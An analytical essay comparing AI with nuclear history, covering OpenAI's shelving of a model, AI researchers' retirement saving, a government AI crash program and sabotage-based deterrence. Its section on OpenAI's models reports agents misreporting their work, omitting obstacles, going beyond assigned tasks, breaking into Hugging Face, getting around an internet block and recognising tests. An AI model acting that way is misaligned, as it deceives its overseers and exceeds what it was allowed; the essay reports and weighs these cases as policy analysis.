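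### Would buyers refuse a dangerous AI system?

The reassuring lesson for AI is that users will refuse a system that is too dangerous. The nuclear record suggests they might do so either because more power would add too little benefit or because the system could harm them too.

The first reason has only a weak counterpart in AI, because more capable systems have so far been worth more to buyers. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), the company charges $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) generated by Astra and $10 per million for Sol. OpenAI evidently expects some customers to pay four times as much for the stronger model, although the list price doesn't show how many do. AI companies' growing revenue also suggests that buyers want more capability.

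AI has diminishing returns too. On one programming test Sol scored less than half a percent below Astra at about a fifth of the cost, so a customer with that kind of work has little reason to buy the stronger model. But once a cheap model does a job well, a better one can add little to that job, though it may still add a lot on harder ones. The radius of blast damage grows with the cube root of a bomb's yield, so engineers in 1961 could calculate what a 100-megaton bomb would gain them. No known physical law sets a level of capability beyond which improving an AI system stops being useful. Such a level may exist, but nobody can count on it to make buyers lose interest before a system becomes dangerous.

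Harm to the user is the more promising reason for restraint. The Air Force staff hesitated over a bomb whose fallout might drift beyond the enemy's country, and a company has a similar reason to avoid an AI agent that might delete its records or spend its money without permission. The company has much less reason to avoid a system that endangers other people instead.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is an example. The company classed the model as "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and then limited the strongest of these capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Professionals who defend or attack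 computer networks have obvious uses for these capabilities, much as SAC had a use for a bomb that could break open a bunker, but the seller limited access to them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The closest parallel in AI to the military rejecting a bomb is a developer withholding its own model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was meant to do complex work in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with less human help than its predecessor. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

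The problem was the model's behavior more than its capabilities. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. It also used outside tools when that was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The company had made progress on what it calls laziness, a model's habit of giving up when a task gets hard. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorized actions. Customers want an agent that keeps working until the job is done, so the pressure to build persistent models will continue.

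It is hard to judge how bad the model was. The public account comes mainly from OpenAI, and the reports do not identify the two safety evaluations in which Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor. That predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had set a high standard by OpenAI's own measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But in simulations by the British government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks, so its perfect score on OpenAI's test is limited evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

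OpenAI also had reasons beyond safety to hold the model back. Its agents had caused several security incidents that year, and another could have driven away customers and brought in regulators. A model that misreports its work is also a worse product. These motives don't make the decision insincere, just as fear of bad publicity didn't make the 1957 study wrong about the 60-megaton bomb. But OpenAI withheld a model whose faults would have annoyed and endangered its own customers, so the decision doesn't show what it would do with a model that served them well and endangered everyone else.

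OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, only seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic was due to start trading on the stock market. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable systems in September, after a different model got around a block on internet access, but by the time it released Astra it had resumed training with internet access cut off.

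The replacement had a related fault. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception." According to a summary quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models scored close to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they act as intended, but they more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust because a model may behave better in tests than at work. The Air Force's planners did not have this problem with a 1,000-megaton bomb, because they could estimate its fallout without building it.

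OpenAI released the model anyway, with closer monitoring, and may have had good reason to think the remaining faults were tolerable. It also has less power to hold anything back than Eisenhower had. He could keep a 60-megaton bomb out of the 1958 tests because both American laboratories that might have built it worked for his government. OpenAI could have withheld only its own model, and its customers could still have bought from Anthropic.

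## Retirement savings as evidence of what insiders believe

AI companies have products and shares to sell, so their public statements are uncertain evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Some people look instead at what insiders do with their own money. A few prominent AI researchers do not save for retirement, and commentators have compared them to nuclear strategists of the 1950s who reportedly stayed out of their employer's pension plan because they expected a war.

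### Ellsberg, Enthoven and the RAND plan

The nuclear story comes from Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017). Ellsberg writes that he and Alain Enthoven, another economist, were the youngest members of their department at RAND. "Neither of us joined the extremely generous retirement plan RAND offered," he recalls, because neither of them, in their late twenties, believed he had "a chance of collecting on it." Ellsberg does not claim that their older colleagues also stayed out of the plan.

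Nobody else seems to have confirmed the story. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* repeats it from the book and mentions only Ellsberg. Ellsberg published the story almost sixty years after the event, in a book meant to alarm readers about nuclear war, but he named a colleague who could have contradicted him. Both men were in their twenties and may also have had ordinary reasons to skip a pension plan. Enthoven left RAND for the Pentagon in 1960, and Ellsberg did the same in 1964, though he later returned. If either man already expected to leave, a RAND pension was worth less to him.

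Ellsberg and Enthoven were strategists, not bomb designers. UMass Amherst's *Ellsberg at RAND* describes Ellsberg's work there as decision theory, war planning, and the command and control of nuclear weapons. A designer knows how much damage a bomb does, but the chance of living to retire depended on how likely war was, which was closer to the strategists' subject. But they relied on the secret estimates behind the missile gap, so their access to secrets frightened them more without making their judgment more accurate.

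The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, remembered a similar mood. In *"Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!"* (1985), he describes sitting in a New York restaurant soon after the war and working out how far the damage from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy, because it seemed useless to make new things. He told this as a story about his own mistake and was glad that other people had gone ahead. He knew what the bomb could do and apparently assumed that someone would soon use it again, but he had no secret forecast of a war.

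### AI researchers who do not save

American workers typically save for retirement through a 401(k), a tax-favored account that an employer sets up and often adds money to. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an article in The Atlantic (Wong, 2025), reported that the heads of two AI safety organizations were not paying into theirs. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said, "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, "if we're around."

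Soares expected extinction, while Hendrycks expected machines to do all the work and left open whether humanity would survive. Others dropped this distinction when they repeated the story. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, wrote that Hendrycks also expected humanity to be gone by then.

Hendrycks had given another reason two years earlier, in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He thought the long-run risk of catastrophe was substantial and wanted money he could get at quickly. Someone with that reason could still save outside a retirement account. Marketplace also interviewed Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife, Sharon. They were paying for an extra, very expensive vacation and were not saving for college, which they did not expect their children to attend.

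Soares repeated his position in October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*, he had not contributed to his 401(k) for a decade, and he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50 percent. The account dated from his time at Google, and people cannot contribute to a former employer's plan, so those contributions would have ended whatever he believed. An estimate about the ten years after 2026 also cannot explain a decision he made around 2016. His statement that he does not save now is better evidence of his current view.

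In November, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts about AI's dangers and their own finances. The table combines two accounts of its report, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Expert | Estimate of the danger from AI | Retirement saving |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
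| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Does not save |
| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% chance of extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time planning for it |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
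| Andreas Kirsch, formerly Google DeepMind | A disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

A high estimate of the danger does not always lead people to stop saving. Six people chosen by a news outlet show this, though they are not a representative sample of the field. Yampolskiy gave the highest estimate and saves all he can, because if he survives he would "prefer not to be poor." Gleave saves more because he fears AI will make it hard for him to earn a living. He has put about half his money into broad global stock funds and part into companies that may profit from AI, including the chipmakers Micron and SK Hynix. If AI turns out to matter little, he expects to lose money on the AI shares but to have many years of wages to make up the loss.

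### Not saving because AI will make everyone rich

Elon Musk gives the same advice as Soares but bases it on the opposite forecast. In January 2026 he said that people should not worry about saving for retirement and that it might not matter in 10 to 20 years. Musk expects AI, robots and cheap energy to bring an age of abundance, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. He has also predicted a "universal high income."

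Olivia Mitchell, a Wharton professor who studies pensions, called this advice risky and potentially damaging, according to the Pension Research Council's *Why Optimism Isn't a Retirement Strategy* (2026). Her main objection, as reported by Dagens PS, is that greater wealth from AI would not necessarily reach everyone. This is a strong objection because Musk's conclusion depends on how the wealth is shared as well as how much AI creates. If Musk is wrong, he will still be comfortable, but a worker who took his advice could reach old age with nothing.

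*Rational retirement plans*, an essay on an internet forum, uses both forecasts to argue against saving for anything more than 20 years away. It predicts superintelligence within that time and argues that savings will be wasted if this goes badly, and that extra money will hardly matter if it goes well because each dollar will buy so much.

The argument leaves out the outcomes between ruin and paradise. Gleave fears that AI will enrich company owners and put workers out of a job, in which case savings would matter more than they do now. One commenter on the essay imagined a period in which AI could cure most diseases, but only for patients who could pay. Others pointed out that savings are useful long before retirement, for instance to someone who loses a job to automation or wants to quit one to work on AI safety.

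An empty retirement account is therefore not enough to tell whether an AI researcher expects extinction, expects abundance, or has put the money somewhere else.

### How much danger would justify not saving?

A simple calculation shows how pessimistic a person must be before saving stops making sense. Suppose savings earn 5 percent a year after inflation. One dollar then grows to 1.05³⁰, or $4.32, in 30 years. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill the saver or make the money worthless. The annual hazard, *h*, is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. If *h* stays constant, the chance of getting through 30 years is (1 − *h*)³⁰, and the expected value of the dollar is

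4.32 × (1 − *h*)³⁰.

The last column of the table assumes that the employer adds a dollar for each one the worker pays in.

| Annual hazard | Chance of getting through 30 years | Expected value of $1 saved | With an employer's matching dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $4.32 | $8.64 |
| 1% | 74% | $3.20 | $6.39 |
| 2% | 55% | $2.36 | $4.72 |
| 5% | 21% | $0.93 | $1.86 |
| 7% | 11% | $0.49 | $0.98 |

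Without an employer contribution, saving is the worse choice on this measure once the hazard exceeds about 4.8 percent a year. Ellsberg called RAND's plan extremely generous. If RAND doubled what he paid in, refusing made financial sense only if he put the hazard above about 6.9 percent a year, which means less than about a 12 percent chance of surviving 30 years. That is consistent with his claim that he did not believe he had a chance of collecting.

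Applied to the AI researchers, the formula gives Soares and Yampolskiy the same annual hazard. A 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the bottom of Soares's range, works out to 6.7 percent a year, as does Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent within a century. On these figures both men have about a one in eight chance of surviving the next 30 years, yet Yampolskiy saves all he can and Soares saves nothing. The formula assumes a constant hazard, which neither of them has endorsed. If Soares thinks most of the danger falls within the next ten years and little comes afterward, his chance of reaching retirement could be close to one in two. A saved dollar would then be worth about $2.16 on average even without an employer's contribution, so he should save.

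Most other estimates in this debate are low enough that saving still makes sense. Mint reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at around 10 percent. If the risk stayed at 10 percent per decade for 30 years, a saved dollar would still have an expected value of $3.15.

The model leaves out some things that affect the answer:

- **Impatience.** Many people would rather have a dollar now than later even if they were certain to live. If someone discounts the future by 2 percent a year for this reason alone, the hazard that justifies refusing an employer's matching dollar falls from 6.9 to about 5.1 percent.
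- **The need for cash.** Money in a retirement account is hard to reach in an emergency, which was Hendrycks's objection in 2023. This too makes refusal easier to justify.
- **Early withdrawal.** Americans who leave an employer can usually take the money out before age 59½ if they pay income tax and a 10 percent penalty. A doubled dollar is still worth $1.80 after the penalty, before tax. Someone who expects a catastrophe in fifteen years could accept the employer's money and withdraw it in five, so fear alone is a poor reason to turn it down.
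- **The falling value of extra money.** An extra dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a person with no other income in old age has a strong reason to save something even if survival is unlikely.

Economists often represent this last point by assuming that each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose a person's life has two equal periods, work and retirement, and that the person has no preference for spending sooner and no retirement income except savings. If the chance of surviving to retire is *p*, the best share of earnings to save is *p*/(1 + *p*). A person certain to survive should save half, and a person with a one-in-eight chance should save one-ninth. The share stays above zero as long as there is any chance of surviving. This is roughly Yampolskiy's reasoning, although it supports saving a little, not as much as possible.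 It is also a possible defense of Soares, who still has the money in his old account. Under Musk's forecast, the same assumption weakens the case for saving, because people who expect to be rich later gain little from having more.

### Fear of nuclear war and saving

Near the end of the Cold War, economists studied whether ordinary people behave like this. Russett and Slemrod's *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that the share of Americans who thought a world war within ten years was at least as likely as not fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent by 1989. If people act on such fears, many should have been saving less than they otherwise would have.

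The economist Joel Slemrod began by studying American saving since the Second World War. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986), he added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of saving. He used the setting of the Doomsday Clock, on which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, as one measure and an index of press coverage as another. He found that Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater. But the *Bulletin* had moved the clock only about once every three or four years, which gave him few changes to compare with saving, and taxes, incomes and the age of the population were changing too. The clock also reflects the opinion of the magazine's experts, which may have differed from what savers thought.

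Slemrod (1990), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, measured fear of war with surveys from nineteen industrialized countries for 1981 to 1984 instead of the Doomsday Clock. Holding other influences on saving constant, he estimated that the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percent higher.

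That effect is too large to believe as a general rule. Even on the more modest reading, where "10 percent" means ten percentage points, the drop in American fear from 52 to 29 percent should have raised saving by about nine percentage points. American saving fell during those years. Something else may have pushed it down, but it would have had to be very strong. Nineteen countries is also a small sample for a study of this kind, so one unusual country can strongly affect the result. The United States may have been one. According to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants, Americans had exceptionally high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest personal saving rates in the industrialized world.

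Russett and Slemrod's survey of individuals, published in 1993, is the best of the three studies. It used telephone interviews from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. Their saving had also changed for the worse, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. A generally gloomy person might both fear war and save little, and questions about personality can only partly rule that out. Still, the study compared people living in the same country at the same time, so differences between nations or decades cannot explain the pattern.

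All three studies found effects in the same direction. They make Ellsberg's story more plausible, because he would have been an extreme case of something many Americans did to a smaller degree. But they measure the effect of fear, whether or not it was justified.

### Interest rates and AI

*AGI and the EMH* (Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, 2023) applies similar reasoning to the bond market. Investors who expected AI to kill everyone would see less point in saving, and those who expected it to make everyone rich would want to spend some of that wealth in advance. Either group would lend less and borrow more, which would raise interest rates. This avoids the problem with the empty retirement account, because rates should rise whichever forecast investors believe.

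In a standard economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

*r* = ρ + *h* + θ*g*,

where ρ is impatience, *h* the annual hazard, *g* the expected growth of people's spending and θ a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value to them. With impatience at 1 percent, growth at 1.5 percent and θ equal to 1, the rate is 2.5 percent. An annual hazard of 5 percent would raise it to 7.5 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year would raise it above 30. At the end of 2022, the US government was paying about 1.6 percent after inflation on 30-year bonds. The three economists concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformation in the next few decades.

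Critics replied that investors may not have considered the possibility. Correcting the price would require investors with a lot of money to take it seriously, and they would gain little from being right about extinction, since they could only spend a little more before it happened. Another problem, suggested by Gleave's behavior, is that people who fear for their jobs may save more, which would hold interest rates down. The formula also assumes that growth is certain, but uncertainty about the future usually makes people save more.

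*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) finds that long-term American bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Perhaps they had feared or hoped for more than each new model delivered. The result does not support the idea that investors were becoming convinced of either extinction or abundance, but it covers only two years and a few releases.

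Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on the bond market, which combines the judgment of many people with money at stake, few of whom know much about AI. The stories about retirement accounts rely on Soares and Hendrycks, who know a great deal about AI but spend their working lives among people who share their worries, as the analysts at RAND did.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Giving up money is some evidence that a person believes what he says. Ellsberg turned down a generous plan when nobody outside RAND would have noticed. Soares and Hendrycks told reporters about their retirement plans, and a story about an empty retirement account is good publicity for a warning about extinction. Their case is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Ellsberg's would be if someone else had confirmed it, though the publicity does not make them insincere. Krueger has made larger sacrifices. Dagens PS reports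 that he turned down lucrative jobs in the AI industry and decided not to have children because of his fears.

Skeptics such as the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have made the opposite point against people who predict disaster, asking why their financial decisions don't reflect their predictions. Yampolskiy's answer meets much of this challenge, since a person who thinks survival is unlikely can still want money in case it happens. Habit and a family's peace of mind are also reasons to keep saving, and Mowshowitz gave peace of mind as one of his.

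Caplan did make a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author. He paid Yudkowsky $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still here in 2030. Over the bet's 13 years, $100 invested at 5 percent after inflation would grow to about $189, so Yudkowsky should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is more than about 6 percent. His acceptance is consistent with his much gloomier public statements, but also with a far milder view.

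Sincere people can be wrong, and Ellsberg came to believe he had been wrong about the missile gap. *A Planetarian Hero Passes*, by Brangan and Heddle, reports that he died in June 2023 at 92. He would therefore have had about thirty years to collect his pension.

His survival is some evidence about the risk, but less than it may seem. Suppose he made the decision in 1959, when he became a permanent employee. If the risk of nuclear war was a constant 7 percent a year, the chance of reaching his sixtieth birthday in 1991 without one was about 10 percent. At 1 percent a year, it was about 72 percent. The absence of a war therefore favors the lower figure by about seven to one. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between a 1 percent annual risk and no risk, and even at 1 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war by 1991 would have been more than one in four. The evidence is also biased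 because people who die in a catastrophe cannot take part in later estimates of the risk. This bias is smaller for nuclear war, which would probably have left survivors, than for an AI disaster that killed everyone.

The risk also varied over time. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. This was an informed guess, but even the lower figure would mean that those two weeks carried as much risk as five or six years at 7 percent a year. If Kennedy was close to right, Ellsberg's pessimism in 1959 was reasonable, although he had based it on missiles that the Soviets had not built.

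## The Manhattan Project and nuclear deterrence as models for AI policy

The Manhattan Project and the theory of deterrence that RAND's strategists helped develop have both become models for AI policy. Some Americans want their government to organize a crash program for advanced AI, as it did for the bomb. Others expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. The two ideas conflict because the threat of sabotage is meant to prevent such a national crash program.

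### The case for a government project

The usual goal of such a program is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI in some form by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence will follow by 2030. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls the project the only sane option. He expects the AI companies to merge their work more or less voluntarily under something like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing, without the military employing the researchers. A core team of a few hundred people would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

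Aschenbrenner bases the forecast on how the Manhattan Project began. Officials were slow to take the bomb seriously, and Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research. Once most of the scientists involved thought a bomb was possible, the government acted. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same course, with the government acting perhaps after a system helps a novice make a biological weapon or after investigators find Chinese spies in the leading laboratories.

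The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar program the first of its 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024. According to MeriTalk, the commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task." A commenter on *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) pointed out that the commission also wanted Congress to grant broad authority for multiyear contracts. In the Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist called the commission's evidence "threadbare."

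A crash program makes sense only if a lead in AI can be decisive and whoever holds that lead can protect it from theft and will use it well. The Manhattan Project and the years after it provide some evidence on all three conditions.

### Money and spies

The Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025). They compare this with Stargate, a privately financed plan for AI data centers whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, or about three to seventeen times as much. In 1942 no company would have paid for a bomb it could not sell, so the government had to. AI companies can raise their own money, which removes one of the main reasons the Manhattan Project needed the government.

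Aschenbrenner's stronger argument is about security. A trained AI model is a set of files called weights, and anyone who copies the files has the model. He thinks no private company could protect them against a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and that only a government could impose the strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection required.

But the Manhattan Project had those advantages and ran under wartime military security, and Klaus Fuchs still passed information from inside Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. Its history therefore doesn't support the belief that government control would be enough. Private companies might do worse, which would justify Aschenbrenner's preference for the government, but his argument also depends on security good enough to preserve a lead.

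A leak would probably do more damage today than it did during the Manhattan Project. Stolen bomb designs saved the Soviets time, but they still had to produce plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough computers to run it. The American lead in AI is also only months long, so a single theft could eliminate it.

### Four years alone with the bomb

Advocates of an AI race want sole possession of the most powerful weapon in the world, which the United States had from 1945 to 1949 with the atomic bomb. This monopoly gave the United States great influence but not control over the Soviet Union. Stalin still blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the Soviet bomb program continued until it succeeded. The United States would probably have had to threaten or start a war to stop the program, and it did neither.

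Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the hope that superintelligence would bring an "eternal 1991," a permanent version of the dominance America had after the Soviet collapse. The end of the American nuclear monopoly is a warning against assuming that any lead will last, but the reasons it ended may not all apply to AI. Owning an atomic bomb did not help American physicists build the next one much faster, and it did nothing to slow Soviet physicists. An AI system that could do AI research might widen its owner's lead every month, and might also let the owner disrupt a rival's computers without starting a war.

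The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on how fast AI can improve itself. If AI research speeds up only moderately, China could catch up by copying and working hard, as the Soviet Union did. But we can infer little from the US nuclear monopoly of 1945 about how long a lead in AI would last if research speeds up enormously.

### Who would control the winner's AI?

Aschenbrenner argues that no chief executive should command a superintelligence, just as no company owns finished nuclear weapons. Elected governments already control armed forces that could seize power, but courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long kept that power in check. He thinks the governance of AI companies has a much worse record, since it failed its first test.

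This is a good reason to distrust private control, but part of the argument also applies to the government. Aschenbrenner warns that a company's chief could stage a coup without the employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. A president with the same AI might not need the generals' cooperation. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system stronger than the world's armies would also be stronger than Congress and the courts. They think a successful crash program would probably destroy the democracy it was meant to defend. That is too confident, since a legislature could set conditions before the system existed, though secrecy would make this harder. Aschenbrenner notes that even the vice president was not told about the bomb, and suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge.

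He also wants democratic allies to take part, and offers the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model. In that secret pact, Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against others without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut off the sharing of nuclear secrets, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. Any ally asked to join an AI project should worry that a later Congress might also break an American promise to share superintelligence.

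### How the threat of sabotage is supposed to work

*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared in March 2025. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI and now leads AI at Meta. They oppose an American bid for an AI monopoly and describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Its reasoning runs as follows:

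1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state. If it lost control of the system, every state would be in danger.
2. Rivals can't trust the leader's promises, so they will regard its project as a threat to their survival.
3. They can damage the project before it succeeds, because it depends on huge data centers, poorly guarded companies and fragile supplies of chips.
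4. The leader foresees this and doesn't try for a monopoly.

The clearest trigger is what the three call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. Sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically attacking data centers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a longer list, based partly on the paper, in order of increasing severity: cyberattacks, covert damage to cables and power lines, the killing of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, small nuclear strikes, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would destroy electronics across the country.

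*Superintelligence Strategy* denies that it calls for such attacks, and describes MAIM as a situation that may soon exist whether or not anyone wants it. The paper also recommends measures to make it safer. States would explain in advance what they would treat as a threat and how they would respond, locate data centers away from cities, and let rivals verify some of what happens inside. They would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that others could no longer disrupt them. The paper therefore contains both a prediction and a recommendation, so whether MAIM is likely to arise should be judged separately from whether it is good policy.

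### MAIM compared with mutual assured destruction

Under mutual assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made it effective, including a clear trigger, and argue that AI sabotage lacks or may lack most of them. The table covers five of these features and splits the response to an attack into two questions.

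| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI research becomes automatic by degrees, perhaps in secret |
| Reliable second strike | Enough weapons survive to hit back | The attack comes first, so no second strike is needed, but it has to get through |
| Clear attribution | The victim knows whom to hit | A cyberattack may leave no reliable sign of who did it |
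| Known level of damage | Planners can estimate the destruction | A project might lose days or years |
| Control of the weapon | A bomb does nothing until someone launches it | An advanced AI system might act against its owner |

The most important difference, shown in the second row, is that under mutual assured destruction a state can build weapons and suffers only if it uses them, while under MAIM it suffers for building. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, largely accept this description. They say MAIM means preemption, not retaliation, and that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. They compare it to the American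 effort to stop Iran's nuclear program.

The reply answers the charge that MAIM needs a second strike, but it also gives up much of the support that MAIM gets from being named after mutual assured destruction, which lasted for decades between two great powers. Unlike China, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Stalin's position between 1945 and 1949 was closer to that of the weaker state in MAIM, because his rival alone had a decisive weapon. He used spies and built his own bomb instead of attacking the American plants. However, he had no practical way to attack them, whereas China could reach an American data center with a cyberattack, so the precedent shows only that trying to catch up is one possible response.

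Sabotage does have a nuclear precedent in wartime. In February 1943, British-trained Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at the Vemork plant in occupied Norway to deny Germany heavy water, a material for reactors. By then Germany had decided against a serious effort to build a bomb. The attack succeeded, but the threat it was meant to stop hardly existed, and peacetime sabotage of an AI project could be similarly misdirected.

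Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if it would never learn who was responsible. That is true of a government worried only about losing its project. But they also say that when diplomacy fails, states can use small attacks to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. MAIM requires attribution for this kind of bargaining, because a government that can't identify the attacker, or can't distinguish sabotage from a software fault, won't know whose line it has crossed or whom to negotiate with.

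MAIM's defenders have a better answer to the complaint that its triggers are unclear. American generals have threatened a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks on the country's infrastructure without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Vague threats can work, although rivals may also have left the grid alone for other reasons. But the example also creates a problem for MAIM, because Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American policy, as set out in 2018, as a reason for China not to sabotage an American AI project.

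### When would a threat be believable?

A threat deters only if carrying it out would make sense, or at least might. Suppose a state expects its rival's project, if left alone, to end in domination with probability *q*, and that this would cost it *D*. Sabotage would prevent that outcome with probability *s*, but would start a war costing *W* with probability *w*. Waiting has an expected cost of *qD*, and attacking one of (1 − *s*)*qD* + *wW*. Attacking is better when

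*sqD* > *wW*.

If the chance of domination is 50 percent, sabotage works half the time, and one attack in ten leads to war, the state should attack when domination would be at least 40 percent as bad as war. If the leader then moves its computers underground and promises massive retaliation, so that sabotage works one time in ten and leads to war three times in ten, domination would have to be more than six times as bad as war to justify an attack. These numbers are invented, but they show why the leader's defenses matter so much. Wildeford and Delaney mention hardening the projects and threatening retaliation as a risky alternative for the United States, and the calculation suggests that doing both could remove the threat of sabotage.

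The threat also has to persuade the leader to stop. In a 2025 RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that a state loses its AI program if it stops and would lose little more if the program were sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to escape. The objection is strong if the program is all the state would lose. But sabotage might also destroy data centers its economy needs or lead to war, and either risk would be a reason to stop.

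Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to continue its bid for dominance. The threat could push the state toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on defenses, and ignoring warnings would reveal its intentions. The original claim was that the threat would deter every power from attempting such a bid. Their reply defends the more modest claim that the threat would slow a bid and change its course.

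The critics at RAND also doubted that either country could carry out the threat. Mazarr writes that without nuclear weapons, neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the few enormous data centers that frontier development requires. Both sides may be right, since delaying one training run takes a much smaller attack than stopping a country's AI industry. But if the attack only causes a delay, the attacker has to repeat it, risking war each time.

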